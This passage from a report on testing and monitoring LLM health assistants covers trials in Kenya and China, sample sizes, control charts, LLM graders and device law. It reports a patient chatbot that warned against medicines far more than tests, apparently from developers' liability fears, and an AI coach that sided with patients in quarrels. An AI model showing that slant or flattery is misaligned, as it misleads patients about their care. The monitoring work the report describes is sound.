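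The LLM cost four US cents per patient, excluding the software, training and staff needed to run the tool. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower per patient in the AI group. The researchers looked at costs only after seeing the main results. Consultations took a median of 11 minutes in both groups, and patients were equally satisfied.

The trial recorded 27 hospital admissions and six deaths, and independent reviewers attributed none of them to the AI. Agweyu and colleagues write in their summary that the assistance "was safe", but later warn that the lack of a difference does not establish equal safety. The later statement is more reliable because the estimate is imprecise. In the analysis, 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group died or were admitted to hospital, a result compatible with anything from a 70% fall in the odds of these outcomes to almost a doubling.

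The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. Two of the researchers held stock options in Penda. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice, but no OpenAI employee took part in the design or analysis.

### Why better decisions can leave outcomes unchanged

A clinician can decide better without patients getting visibly better, and in primary care there are several reasons to expect this.

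Most patients recover even when their care includes an error. A child with a cold, for example, usually recovers with or without an unnecessary antibiotic. In the control group, treatment succeeded for 98% of patients, even though the first study suggests that physicians would find errors in a large share of such visits. A perfect tool could therefore have prevented at most 20 treatment failures per 1,000 patients.

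Other errors cause harm much later. A woman whose high blood pressure goes unnoticed will probably feel well when the research assistant phones on day 14. She may have a stroke as a result ten years later, too late to be counted in a two-week trial.

Even when the AI's advice is right, the patient's outcome depends on later steps. The officer has to act on the alert, and the patient has to afford the medicine, take it and return if it doesn't work.

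Conditions at Penda's clinics may have narrowed the gap between the groups. The clinics already audited care and gave clinicians feedback, and an older system of fixed reminders had raised adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90%. Clinics with weaker routines might gain more. Officers in the control group also worked alongside colleagues who had the tool, and some had probably used an earlier version. If clinicians learn from the alerts, as Korom and colleagues believe, the control group already had part of the benefit.

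A rough calculation shows how a tool can prevent many diagnostic errors but few treatment failures. In the first study, AI Consult prevented about 55 diagnostic errors per 1,000 visits. If one in 50 of those errors would have led to a treatment failure within two weeks, the tool would prevent about one failure per 1,000 patients, lowering the failure rate from 2.0% to 1.9%. One in 50 is a guess, but the true share is unlikely to be high because so many visits contain errors and so few treatments fail.

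The ratings still have value. Clinics would have good reason to want a tool that reduced real diagnostic errors, even if it did nothing else. But a service that reports better-rated decisions should make clear that this is an improvement at an early step.

### Why the next trial might need more than 100,000 patients

The researchers planned their trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, which is a great deal to ask of a pop-up. The number of patients a trial needs depends mostly on the size of the difference it is looking for. For an 80% chance of detecting a change from a rate *p*₁ to a rate *p*₂, each group needs about

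7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The difference is squared, so a trial looking for half the difference needs roughly four times as many patients. The total then has to grow by half, because patients of the same officer tend to have similar results, and a little more to allow for patients who drop out. With the trial's own assumptions for both, the totals come out as follows:

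| Change to detect | Patients needed in total |
|---|---|
| Treatment failure, 2% to 1% | 7,700 |
| Treatment failure, 2% to 1.5% | 36,000 |
| Hospital admission or death, 0.4% to 0.3% | 180,000 |
| Treatment failure, 2% to 1.9% | 1,000,000 |

The trial's target was 9,000, close to the figure in the first row. If AI Consult reduces treatment failure by about a quarter, a trial four times as large would probably have shown it.

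After an early safety review, two outside academics calculated that the trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in rare events such as hospital admissions and deaths. The team decided against an extension because of the cost and effort. At the trial's pace, enrolling 100,000 patients would have taken almost two and a half years, and by then few clinics would still have been using the model being tested.

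A trial could choose patients who are more likely to do badly. If treatment failed in 10% of them, about 6,700 patients would be enough to detect a fall to 7.5%. Older people with several illnesses might be such a group, and only 1.5% of patients in the study in Kenya were over 55. The result would apply only to patients like them, but they are also the patients bad advice could harm most.

### When patients consult the chatbot first

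In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that patients used themselves and found effects that nobody would have noticed by reading its messages. The trial ran for a month in mid-2025 at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China. The hospital is not a primary care clinic, but its patients book directly with a specialist, without seeing a family doctor first. The average visit lasts nine minutes.

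The researchers first randomly assigned 117 of 179 physicians to see some patients with chatbot access and the other 62 to see only patients without it. They then offered the chatbot to a random half of the patients who booked online with the 117, so they could compare patients with and without access who saw the same physician. Comparison with the 62 physicians showed whether seeing patients who had chatbot advice also changed how doctors treated their other patients.

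Patients with access to the chatbot received a link after booking, on average a day before the visit. They could describe their symptoms and ask questions, and they saw an on-screen reminder to follow their doctor's advice. They used the chatbot before only 17% of visits.

The chatbot warned patients about medicines far more often than about tests. It attached a warning to 70% of its mentions of ordinary medicines, 88% of its mentions of antibiotics and 91% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine. It recommended tests without a warning 94.5% of the time. It usually raised these subjects itself. Patients mentioned medicines in 11% of their messages, and the chatbot mentioned them in 59% of its replies.

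Chen and colleagues attribute this pattern to developers' fear of liability. A developer could be blamed for a harmful drug recommendation but hardly for an unnecessary blood test, which the patient or insurer pays for. The researchers gave the same patient messages to six well-known models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and all six recommended tests far more readily than medicines. The models varied widely in how cautious they were about medicines, which suggests that developers' choices, as well as medical evidence, affect the models' advice.

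The physicians' decisions moved in the same direction as the advice:

| | Usual rate | Change when patients were offered the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Visit ended with a prescription | 87% | down 4.6 points |
| Visit included a diagnostic test | 23% | up 2.7 points |

Part of the fall in prescriptions came from traditional medicine (2.2 points) and antibiotics (1.5 points). Total spending did not change significantly, because patients spent less on medicines and somewhat more on tests. Patients offered the chatbot were also slightly less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks. That result was only marginally significant, and it could mean that they had recovered or had gone elsewhere for care.

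These figures cover all visits by patients who were offered the chatbot, including the 83% of visits with no chatbot use beforehand. If the offer had no effect on non-users, all of the change must come from users, and dividing 4.6 by 0.17 gives a fall of 27 percentage points in their chance of a prescription. That is surprisingly large because conversations averaged only 1.25 exchanges, so one question and one answer would have had to change the outcome of about one in four users' visits. The randomisation strongly supports the direction of the effect, but its size needs confirmation elsewhere. When the researchers counted only each patient's first visit, the fall in antibiotics was no longer statistically significant.

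The effect also depended on physicians' attitudes. It was strong among those who said they welcomed what patients had learned elsewhere, and mostly absent among those who thought patients should strictly follow orders. Physicians did not change how they treated patients without access, and their practice showed no lasting change after the trial.

In a survey, patients with access to the chatbot were less satisfied, found communication with the doctor less smooth and were less inclined to follow the doctor's advice. This is weak evidence, because only 13% of patients answered, and fewer did so in the chatbot group. Hospital records showed no change in whether patients bought their medicines or completed their tests. The physicians thought patients who had used AI were less compliant, but clearer about their symptoms and easier to talk to.

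### What a reviewer of the messages would miss

If a GP reviewed this chatbot's messages the way Alan's GPs reviewed Mo's, the GP could approve every message that day without noticing that the chatbot was steering patients away from medicines and towards tests. For example, one reply might warn a patient that antibiotics can cause diarrhoea and should not be taken without a doctor's advice, and another might suggest a blood count for a woman who is always tired. Both are accurate and sensible, so the GP would rate them good.

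A service could find the slant by counting recommendations over thousands of conversations, as Chen and colleagues did, but the counts would not show what doctors did in response. If the hospital offered the chatbot to all of its roughly 900 daily patients and the effect stayed the same, about 24 more visits a day would include a test. Laboratory staff would notice the extra work, but without a comparison group nobody could tell what caused it.

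It is unclear whether these changes are good for patients. Hospitals in China prescribe too many antibiotics, so fewer prescriptions may well be an improvement. In a clinic that already prescribes carefully, the same warnings could lead patients with pneumonia to refuse antibiotics they need. Chen and colleagues do not claim an overall benefit or harm, and two weeks of return visits to one hospital would not be enough to show either.

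### Other trials of patient-facing assistants

Several other studies in 2026 have tested assistants that patients use directly, but on narrower questions. Chen and colleagues describe a randomised trial by Tao and colleagues in which a chatbot took patients' histories and suggested diagnoses and tests before the patients saw a specialist. It shortened consultations and improved coordination and patients' satisfaction. This chatbot did part of the doctor's preparation, whereas the one in Sichuan advised patients separately, which may explain why satisfaction rose in Tao's trial but fell in Sichuan.

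Google Research's *SymptomAI* reports a study of 13,917 people, each randomly assigned to one of five AI agents that asked about symptoms and suggested possible causes. A registry entry copied by Syfrah describes a larger study, with a target of 40,000 users of Google's Fitbit app. It compares three versions of a tool that helps people judge how urgent their symptoms are and prepare for a visit. The study's main outcome is users' same-day rating of the experience. Everyone in both studies uses an AI, so the studies can show which version works better but not whether people would be better off without one.

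Included Health, an American provider of virtual care, gave an AI assistant to half of its patients for seven weeks while clinicians read every clinical conversation daily. The company reports 65% fewer unnecessary handoffs to staff for standard-risk questions and a patient experience similar to the comparison group's. Missed handoffs, where the assistant should have passed a patient to staff but didn't, are a more important measure.

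### Google's nationwide study

Google's next step after Boston is a randomised trial with patients from across the United States. Schaekermann and Chen (2026) announced it in February in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, with Included Health as the partner and ethics approval still to come. In March, Thng (2026) wrote in *Get a fuller picture with Fitbit's personal health coach* that a study called "Get care now" would open within weeks. This is almost certainly the same trial, because the partner and design match. Google has since said that the nationwide study is under way.

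According to Google's help page, the study takes the first 5,000 eligible people who complete it. Participants must be at least 21, use the Google Health app in English on an Android phone, and want an urgent video visit for themselves. A randomly chosen group first chats with an AI about their symptoms, and the AI prepares a summary for both patient and clinician. The others go straight to the video visit. *Get Care Now on Fitbit*, Google's recruitment page, offers a free visit, plus a $50 gift card for completing every step, including a survey two weeks later.

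The main safeguard is the visit itself, where a licensed clinician sees every patient and is solely responsible for diagnosis and treatment. Google limits the AI to common complaints such as coughs, stomach trouble and rashes, and tells people with an emergency to call for help instead. In Boston, a doctor also watched each chat. If nobody does so here, a patient who reads something wrong or frightening won't hear it corrected until the video call. That wait should be much shorter than in Boston, where the appointment came a few days after the chat.

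Google does not appear to have published results by early October 2026. With 2,500 people in each group, the trial could detect a difference in recovery of roughly three percentage points if about 80% have recovered after two weeks. If no patient in the AI group came to serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as one in 800. Every patient also sees a clinician, so the trial can show whether an AI interview improves a video visit, but not what happens to patients who get only the AI's advice.

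## What must be monitored after launch, and how?

A trial follows its patients for a few weeks, but an AI assistant in routine use may run for years, during which its patients, its software and the clinicians who check it all change. A service therefore has to keep collecting figures that would reveal a fault and decide in advance what staff will do when a figure gets worse.

Many AI health tools reach clinics without a plan for monitoring them after launch. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found such a plan for only 9% of tools registered with the FDA. Radiology has the most FDA-approved AI tools, yet most of those in use lack robust performance monitoring, according to Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026). Published accounts of LLMs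 in health services may also report only how many people use them. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes how Duke's health system introduced Scout, which answers clinicians' questions about a patient's record. The study did not recheck Scout's accuracy or follow patients' health.

### Seven signals and their blind spots

| Signal | Usual delay | What it misses |
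|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' ratings | Minutes to days | Errors the clinician overlooks, and conversations nobody reads |
| Hidden or corrected messages | Minutes | The same errors |
| Escalations | None | Patients the assistant should have escalated but didn't |
| Complaints | Days to months | Patients who never learn that the advice was wrong |
| Repeat contacts | Days to weeks | Patients who go elsewhere or give up |
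| Emergency visits | Days to months, depending on access to hospital records | Visits to hospitals outside the linked records |
| Deaths | Weeks to months | Nearly all errors, because so few end in death |

Some of these figures can improve even when the assistant has not. If GPs hide one message a week instead of five, the assistant may have got better, or the GPs may be reading less carefully. Planting test errors, like those placed among draft replies, can show which explanation is right.

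User feedback is a weak signal even when the users are doctors. Stanford's ChatEHR lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's record. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 5% of users rated its answers. Of the ratings for summaries of a patient's history, 72.6% were positive. But an automated check of 719 summaries from a 10% sample of conversations found an average of 2.33 claims per summary that the record did not support. Many of these may have been trivial, and half the summaries contained at most one. Still, a clinician who reads a summary instead of the record is unlikely to notice its errors.

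Patients are in a worse position to judge. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) concludes that complaints and reports of serious incidents are unlikely to be enough on their own.

### The patients who were not escalated

Suppose an assistant handles 10,000 conversations in three months, and 100 of the patients have a real emergency:

| | Emergency | No emergency |
|---|---|---|
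| Escalated | 80 | 420 |
| Not escalated | 20 | 9,480 |

Doctors who review all 500 escalations will find that 16% were real emergencies. That figure would be the same if the assistant had missed two emergencies or 200, because the missed emergencies are all among the cases it did not escalate (the second row), which the doctors have not read.

They can read a random sample of the 9,500 conversations in that row. If they read 600, they can expect to find about one of the 20 missed emergencies, but there is a 27% chance they will find none.

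Linked records are more efficient. The service uses them to find which of the 9,500 patients visited an emergency department, were admitted to hospital or died within a week. If 2% did, doctors have 190 conversations to read, which should include most of the 20 missed emergencies along with many followed by visits unrelated to the chat. But an insurer's app or a GP practice may not have access to hospital data, and even a good link can take weeks to deliver it. A service without a link can phone a random sample of patients and ask what happened to them, as the Dutch researchers did with callers who had chest pain.

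Random sampling is still necessary because a lot of bad advice never leads to a hospital visit. For example, if an assistant frightened people about harmless moles, the problem would not show up in emergency records.

### How many conversations must reviewers read?

Suppose that 0.5% of conversations contain a serious error. The rule of three, turned round, gives the number of conversations that reviewers must read for a 95% chance of meeting at least one:

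3 ÷ 0.005 = 600

They can expect about three errors in those 600 conversations, which take 30 hours to read at three minutes each. If they recognise only half of the errors, they need to read about 1,200 conversations to find three. A sample of this size can alert a service to a problem, but three errors are too few to measure the error rate with any precision.

People are also bad at work like reading 600 conversations to find three errors. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which even motivated people struggled to watch for rare events for more than 30 minutes. Keeping sessions short and planting errors in some conversations would help keep reviewers alert.

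Physicians have done audits of this size. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues) describes a review of 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics, almost certainly Penda's, where an LLM checked clinicians' work. A random sample that large has a 95% chance of including at least one case of a fault that occurs in one record in 500.

The makers of Ash, a mental health chatbot, tried both random and targeted review. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) drew 20,000 conversations from live use and looked for any in which a user mentioned suicide or self-harm and Ash failed to offer crisis help. Clinicians read 600 at random, without knowing how the software had classified them. Six contained a risk of suicide or self-harm, and Ash had given crisis information in all six. The researchers calculate that Ash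 fails to offer crisis help when it should in at most 0.5% of all conversations.

That bound is correct but misleadingly reassuring, because only six of the 600 conversations involved a user who needed crisis help. Ash succeeded in all six, but with so few cases, it could still be failing up to 39% of such users.

The targeted review found failures that the random one had not. An LLM screened all 20,000 conversations and flagged 800, and clinicians read the 344 of these that Ash's own safety filter had not caught. They confirmed a risk in 80. Ash had given crisis information in 77 of these, but not in the other three, which were about self-harm. The researchers counted all three as failures, although they had arguments for excusing each. This is to their credit, since four of the six worked for the company that makes Ash.

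### A control chart for poor messages

A control chart helps staff to distinguish a real change from ordinary ups and downs. Suppose a service takes its baseline from Mo, whose GPs rated 3.6% of messages poor in 2024, and that clinicians rate 400 messages a week, close to the number in that study. The expected number of poor messages is

400 × 0.036 = 14.4

The count will vary by chance, with a standard deviation (a measure of its typical spread) of

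√(400 × 0.036 × 0.964) ≈ 3.7

The alarm limit is conventionally set three standard deviations above the expected number, which puts it at 25.6 poor messages a week. A week with 20 is unremarkable, but 26 or more should trigger an investigation. Staff would first read the poor messages, then check whether the software, the patients or the reviewers had changed that week.

If nothing has changed, the count will still reach 26 about once every 320 weeks, so the chart will give a false alarm roughly every six years. That rate is manageable for one chart, but a service that keeps 20 of them, for different topics and groups of patients, will have a false alarm about every four months. Staff who investigate several of these and find nothing may stop taking alarms seriously.

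The calculation also depends on a baseline that Alan's GPs measured on only 1,265 messages. The true rate could have been 4.5%, and the same limit would then produce about two false alarms a year. Poor messages also tend to cluster, because an assistant that misunderstands a patient early may send several in a row. A service should therefore recalculate its limits from its own data after the first few months.

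The lower limit is also useful. A week with three or fewer poor messages would be surprisingly good, and the most likely explanation may be that someone approved messages without reading them.

The chart needs enough ratings to work. Under Alan's 2026 terms, clinicians check a random sample of about one answer in 200, so Mo would have to send about 80,000 answers to get 400 ratings from that sample.

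### Slow drift

Drift is a change in performance over time caused by changes in patients, medical practice or the software. It can be too gradual for a weekly limit to detect. If the share of poor messages rises from 3.6% to 5%, the service can expect 20 poor messages a week, and most weeks will stay below the limit of 26.

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses from week to week. The service picks a reference value between the normal count and the count it wants to detect, here 17. Each week it subtracts 17 from the number of poor messages and adds the result to a running total, which it resets to zero if it becomes negative. It investigates when the total reaches 15. With 20 poor messages every week, the total rises from zero by three a week and reaches 15 in the fifth week, although no single week looks alarming.

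| True share of poor messages | Average wait for an alarm, weekly limit of 26 | Average wait for an alarm, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6% (no change, so the alarm is false) | about 6 years | more than 10 years |
| 4.5% | 24 weeks | 12 weeks |
| 5% | 9 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 7.2% | 1 to 2 weeks | 2 weeks |

These are approximate figures. The weekly limit is at least as quick when the rate suddenly doubles, so it makes sense to use both.

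Neither chart can show whether the assistant has become worse or the reviewers stricter. To check, the service can mix some previously marked conversations into each month's review. If reviewers give these conversations lower marks than before, their standard has changed.

LLMs also drift differently from earlier medical AI. A model trained to predict one illness from one hospital's records gets worse as the hospital's patients change, and its owners can plan for that. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, point out that LLMs are not trained for a particular clinic's patients, so their performance will not necessarily decline steadily. It can still change, for instance because an LLM's medical knowledge goes out of date or the supplier alters the model, possibly without telling the clinic.

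One proposal is to pool the signals from tasks that depend on the same ability. For example, a hospital might use one LLM to summarise hospital stays, write up consultations and draft discharge instructions. The LLM occasionally omits something in each task, but too rarely to raise concern. By pooling the signals from all three tasks, staff could see that the omissions happen when the input is too long, and fix the problem in all three at once. A primary care service could do the same with its advice chat and its draft replies, if both use the same model.

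### A second LLM as grader

A second LLM can read every conversation, which no clinic could afford to have its doctors do. The service gives this LLM the conversation, the relevant guidance and marking rules, and it returns a grade with reasons.

Mayo Clinic has compared such a grader with physicians on real patients' questions to AIVA, its assistant for questions before and after surgery. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026) refined the grader's instructions on 132 invented questions, then left them unchanged while it graded 1,285 exchanges with 112 patients. Two physicians had already judged each exchange independently, with a third to help settle disagreements. The grader and the physicians chose the same category, out of four, for 93.1% of the exchanges. The grader's kappa, a score on which 0 means agreement no better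 than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.852.

The errors the grader missed matter more than its overall agreement with the physicians. It passed 35 of the 357 answers the physicians judged incorrect (about 10%) and rejected 50 of the 928 they judged correct (about 5%).

Suppose a service used a grader this good on 10,000 conversations, of which 50 contained a serious error. It would flag about 580, including 45 of the 50. Clinicians would find a serious error in about one in 13 of the flagged conversations, but only about three errors if they read 580 random conversations instead. This assumes that serious errors are as easy to spot as the average error at Mayo, where "incorrect" also covered incomplete answers and questions AIVA had no material to answer. Subtle errors are probably harder to spot.

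Grow Therapy, an American mental health company, has run a programme like this for its AI coach, which talks to patients between therapy sessions. Across 352,649 conversations, one LLM checked patients' messages for danger as they arrived, and another graded each conversation. Clinicians first read the conversations with a safety alert, then a larger share of the poorly graded and unusually long ones, and a random sample of the rest.

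Scult and colleagues, three of whom worked for the company, describe two faults that the clinicians found. The safety check interrupted people with panic-like symptoms and sent them to crisis services they did not need, so the company adjusted the threshold. The coach was also too quick to take the patient's side in quarrels with other people, which patients who enjoy being told they are right will not report as a fault.

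### When the grader makes the same mistakes

At Mayo, the assistant and the grader both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Collaco and colleagues gave the grader additional approved guidance, which should help. But if the model has learned something false about a drug, it may make the error as the assistant and miss it as the grader.

Using a model from another company as the grader solves only part of the problem. *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications* compared graders on replies to patients' messages. GPT-4 gave higher marks to replies from a tool built on GPT-4 than to clinicians' own, and so did graders built on Gemini and Llama. Either the AI replies were better or all three models tend to score the same kind of prose highly. Clinicians' marks did not favour the tool as uniformly.

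Graders are also worse at noticing what is missing from an answer. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, an LLM and a senior ophthalmologist graded answers to eye questions. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.788 for accuracy but only 0.436 for completeness. The two human doctors agreed only moderately with each other on completeness (0.572), so part of the difficulty is deciding what a complete answer needs. A grader may therefore pass a chat in which the assistant never asked the woman with heartburn about the stairs.

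A checklist can make the task easier because it asks specific questions, such as whether the assistant checked if upper-body discomfort gets worse with exertion, rather than whether the conversation was safe. The service can also plant known errors and count how many the grader finds. Neither step reveals a fault that nobody has thought of, so the random sample has to include conversations that the grader passed.

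The grader also needs monitoring. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, recommends audit logs, records of the version in use and repeated validation, and warns that graders may be less reliable for some groups of patients. A service should keep a few hundred conversations that clinicians have graded and rerun them whenever the grader changes. If the service replaces the assistant and the grader in the same week, it won't know which change caused a jump in the scores.

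### Changing the model

Halfway through the Boston study of AMIE, after 50 conversations, Brodeur and colleagues switched the system from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because the research system lacked computing power and replies had become slow. The switch solved the delays, and they expected only a minimal loss of performance.

They may well have been right, but the study was too small to confirm it. With about 50 patients for each model, it had only about an even chance of detecting even a fall in diagnostic accuracy from 90% to 75% as statistically significant. There were no safety stops, but the upper bound on their rate is about 6% for either model alone, compared with 3% for the two combined.

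Switching the base model was a reasonable risk because a doctor was watching every chat. A service without live supervision should treat a new base model as a new version and test it again. Doing nothing is also a risk, because patients abandon a chat that keeps them waiting. The best preparation is to have a backup model that has already passed the tests.

A service has to fix the version of every component and store the version number with each message so that it knows what it is running. Some suppliers make this difficult. When Pulse Today reported the test in which ChatGPT Health missed emergencies, OpenAI said in part that it continuously updates and refines the model. Those updates may improve the product, but they also mean that any test results may describe a version patients no longer use. A service that depends on such a model can run the same few dozen test cases every day, so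 that it at least notices when the answers change.

Stanford keeps a set of test cases with clinician-approved answers for each of ChatEHR's automated tasks, and Shah and colleagues rerun these cases whenever a supplier updates or withdraws a model. They also periodically re-extract some of the test patients' records, because a change in the record system can spoil the AI's input even if the model stays the same. Grow Therapy first tests new instructions on simulated conversations, then compares the old and new versions on live users.

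The comparison should look at individual cases as well as totals. For example, the old and new versions might each miss 10 of 1,000 simulated emergencies, but eight of the new version's misses might be cases that the old version caught. The totals would not show these eight new errors. Clinicians should read all eight cases before approving the update, since the cases may have something in common, such as patients who mention their symptoms late. The new version can then run silently beside the old one before a small share of patients gets it.

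Rollback means returning to an earlier version, a narrower scope or care without the AI. Returning to an earlier version works only while the supplier still offers the old model, so a service should find out when support ends. Rollback protects later patients but doesn't help those who have already read bad advice. Staff can find and contact those patients if the service logged which version produced each message.

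### The groups that pilots left out

Pilots tend to exclude the people most likely to have trouble with the assistant. In Boston, entry rules on language and devices narrowed the group. Of those who took part, 46% gave themselves the highest possible score for skill with technology, and 55% felt extremely confident filling in medical forms, according to Brodeur and colleagues. When a service opens to everyone, its users will include kinds of people the assistant hasn't been tested with.

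An overall figure can hide a problem in a small group. Suppose patients over 75 send 20 of the 400 weekly messages, and the share of replies to them that are poor triples from 3.6% to 10.8%. The expected weekly total of poor replies across all patients rises only from 14.4 to 15.8, which no chart would detect quickly.

Random sampling has the same weakness, because reviewers would have to read 12,000 conversations to find 600 with a group that makes up 5% of users. The service should sample each group separately and review enough conversations from each, though it then has to weight the results to get an overall rate. If a group is so small that 600 conversations would take years to collect, simulated patients and follow-up calls can provide some of the missing evidence.

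Finding no significant differences between patient groups also does not prove that they are treated equally. The abstract of the ChatGPT Health study, reproduced by the University of Nebraska Medical Center, reports no significant effects of race, gender or barriers to care on the advice, but adds that the data did not rule out differences large enough to matter.

Reviewers should read each conversation in its original language, because a translation can hide the confusion they are looking for. The LLM grader needs separate validation in each language. To check for problems related to disability, the service can invite patients to record any access needs, such as a screen reader or easy-to-read text, and then compare how often these patients and others abandon a chat or phone instead.

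People without a suitable device, or without the confidence to use one, never appear in the assistant's logs. To find them, a practice has to compare the assistant's users with its full patient list. If 20% of its patients are over 70 but only 3% of conversations come from them, the practice would learn little about that age group even from perfect ratings. It should also check whether the phone queue has grown for patients who still depend on it.

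### Who acts on an alarm

Monitoring protects patients only if the people who see the results have the authority to act on them. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes Stanford Health Care's programme, which checks whether a system is running properly, whether it performs accurately and whether it still benefits clinicians and patients. For each measure, the monitoring plan specifies when staff will review it, who must respond and what they will do.

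The Institute for Healthcare Improvement reports that some organisations make three people jointly responsible for each model: a clinician, a data scientist and an IT specialist. It also warns that most health systems don't have the staff or money to monitor comprehensively. A small practice could share the data scientist with its neighbours, but it needs its own clinician.

For an advice chat, a plan might look like this:

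| Event | Who is alerted | First step |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer finds a dangerous message | Duty GP and clinical lead | Phone the patient, and switch off that topic within the hour |
| 26 or more poor messages in a week | Clinical lead and data scientist | Read all of them within two working days |
| The assistant loses access to medication lists | IT specialist and duty GP | Stop all advice about medicines |
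| Test answers change without an update | Data scientist | Return to the backup model until clinicians have checked the new answers |

Any duty clinician should be able to switch the assistant off at once without asking permission, because a delay may harm a patient much more than the extra waiting time caused by an unnecessary shutdown. Restarting is less urgent, so it can require the clinical lead's approval and a written explanation of what went wrong. At Grow Therapy, a therapist can turn the AI coach off for one patient or for all of their patients. If a safety alert pauses a conversation, the therapist decides whether to restore the coach.

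Staff can switch off advice on one topic, advice to one group of patients, or one version of the system. They will act sooner on a fault, such as one in advice about children's fevers, if they don't have to close the whole service to deal with it.

Care then has to continue without the assistant. If 40 chats are open and two GPs take over, spending ten minutes on each, the last patient waits more than three hours. The service needs a way to put the most urgent chats first and a fixed message telling everyone else what has happened and when to call an ambulance. If no clinician is on duty, as may happen at 3 am, patients need a telephone service that has agreed in advance to take them. Canada's directive on automated decisions by government, quoted in *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (2023), requires a contingency plan or backup system for when the automated system is unavailable.

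An assistant becomes harder to do without the longer it runs. Kellogg and colleagues warn that clinicians may lose skills they have handed to an LLM, and that a hospital may then hesitate to switch the LLM off even after seeing its performance fall. They recommend that staff regularly do important tasks without AI. A primary care service could switch off its assistant for one planned afternoon each month, while GPs take patients' histories themselves and managers measure waiting times.

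## What do law and regulators require, and who is liable?

Most legal duties depend on whether an AI assistant counts as a medical device. If it does, its maker has to register or certify it, monitor it after sale and report serious incidents to a regulator. Otherwise, most of those duties don't apply, and the health service has to do more of the checking itself. A clinician's review can exempt software from the device rules in the United States, but much less often in Britain or the European Union.

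### Intended purpose

In Great Britain, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. The regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), infers that intention from the instructions, labelling and advertising. MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) gives nine worked examples of tools that listen to consultations and write them up. The examples apply the general definition of a device, so they are a reasonable guide to chats and reply drafts too.

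Two of the examples describe identical software. A tool that summarises a consultation for the doctor to correct is not a device, but it becomes one if the maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning".

A disclaimer does not help a manufacturer that makes medical claims in its other materials. Mo operates in France, under EU law, but a British regulator would consider Alan's disclaimer about diagnosis together with its advertising of a "medical assistant".

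### One chat and one drafting tool

Suppose an advice chat tells the woman with heartburn that she probably has acid reflux and should try an antacid. It is suggesting a diagnosis and a treatment, so in Britain it is almost certainly a medical device. The maker can declare for itself that a device in risk class I meets the rules, but an independent body has to certify devices in class IIa and above. Software that allows "direct diagnosis" is in class IIa, and the MHRA says an indicative diagnosis may be enough to put a product used by lay people in that class.

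The EU's Medical Device Regulation leads to a similar result. Under its Rule 11, software is at least class IIa if it provides information used to make decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The class is higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death, which is hard to rule out for a chat that accepts chest symptoms. Because the rule covers software that informs a person's decisions, it still applies when a clinician reviews the output.

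American law gives the clinician a larger role. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals (Cooley, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, 2026). It must work with medical information and support a health professional's decisions. The professional must also be able to independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software (Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026).

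The advice chat fails this test because its user is a patient. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's existing policies still apply to device software for patients and caregivers, and the training organisation CITI Program calls such software "generally device territory". The FDA may not have reviewed a particular health chatbot, however, because some products give only general information and the agency chooses not to enforce its rules on some low-risk devices.

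A tool that drafts replies can fall on either side of the line, depending on what it writes:

| What the tool produces | Great Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| A letter restating what the GP has already decided | Not a device | Probably not a device |
| A draft suggesting a diagnosis or treatment, with a basis the nurse can check | Probably a device | Possibly exempt |
| The same draft without a basis the nurse can check | A device | Probably a device |
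| The same advice, sent without a clinician | A device | A device |

*Likely device status, applying the MHRA's examples and the American criteria to reply drafts*

One inbox product may do all of these things. A draft confirming an appointment is administrative, but one telling a patient who feels dizzy on new blood pressure tablets to halve the dose is recommending treatment. A maker who wants to stay outside the device rules in Britain has to prevent drafts that recommend treatment, because a nurse's approval does not change their purpose.

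The American exemption favors software that shows its sources. Sources let physicians check the advice, but physicians in the experiment by Chanda and colleagues were more willing to accept wrong advice when a citation seemed to support it.

### Duties at four moments

For software that is a medical device, the main duties under British, EU and American device law are as follows:

| Moment | Great Britain | European Union | United States |
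|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Registration, and certification from class IIa upwards | CE mark, with certification from class IIa upwards | FDA authorisation for most devices of moderate or high risk |
| During a pilot | Notice to the MHRA and ethics review, if the pilot is a clinical investigation of an uncertified device | Ethics review and notice to, or approval from, the national authority, on the same condition | Ethics review for a clinical investigation, plus FDA permission if the risk is significant |
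| When the model changes | The certifying body reviews significant changes | The certifying body reviews significant changes | New FDA submission for significant changes, unless an authorised plan covers them |
| After an incident | The maker reports serious incidents to the MHRA | The maker reports within 15 days, or 10 after a death | The maker reports deaths and serious injuries within 30 days |

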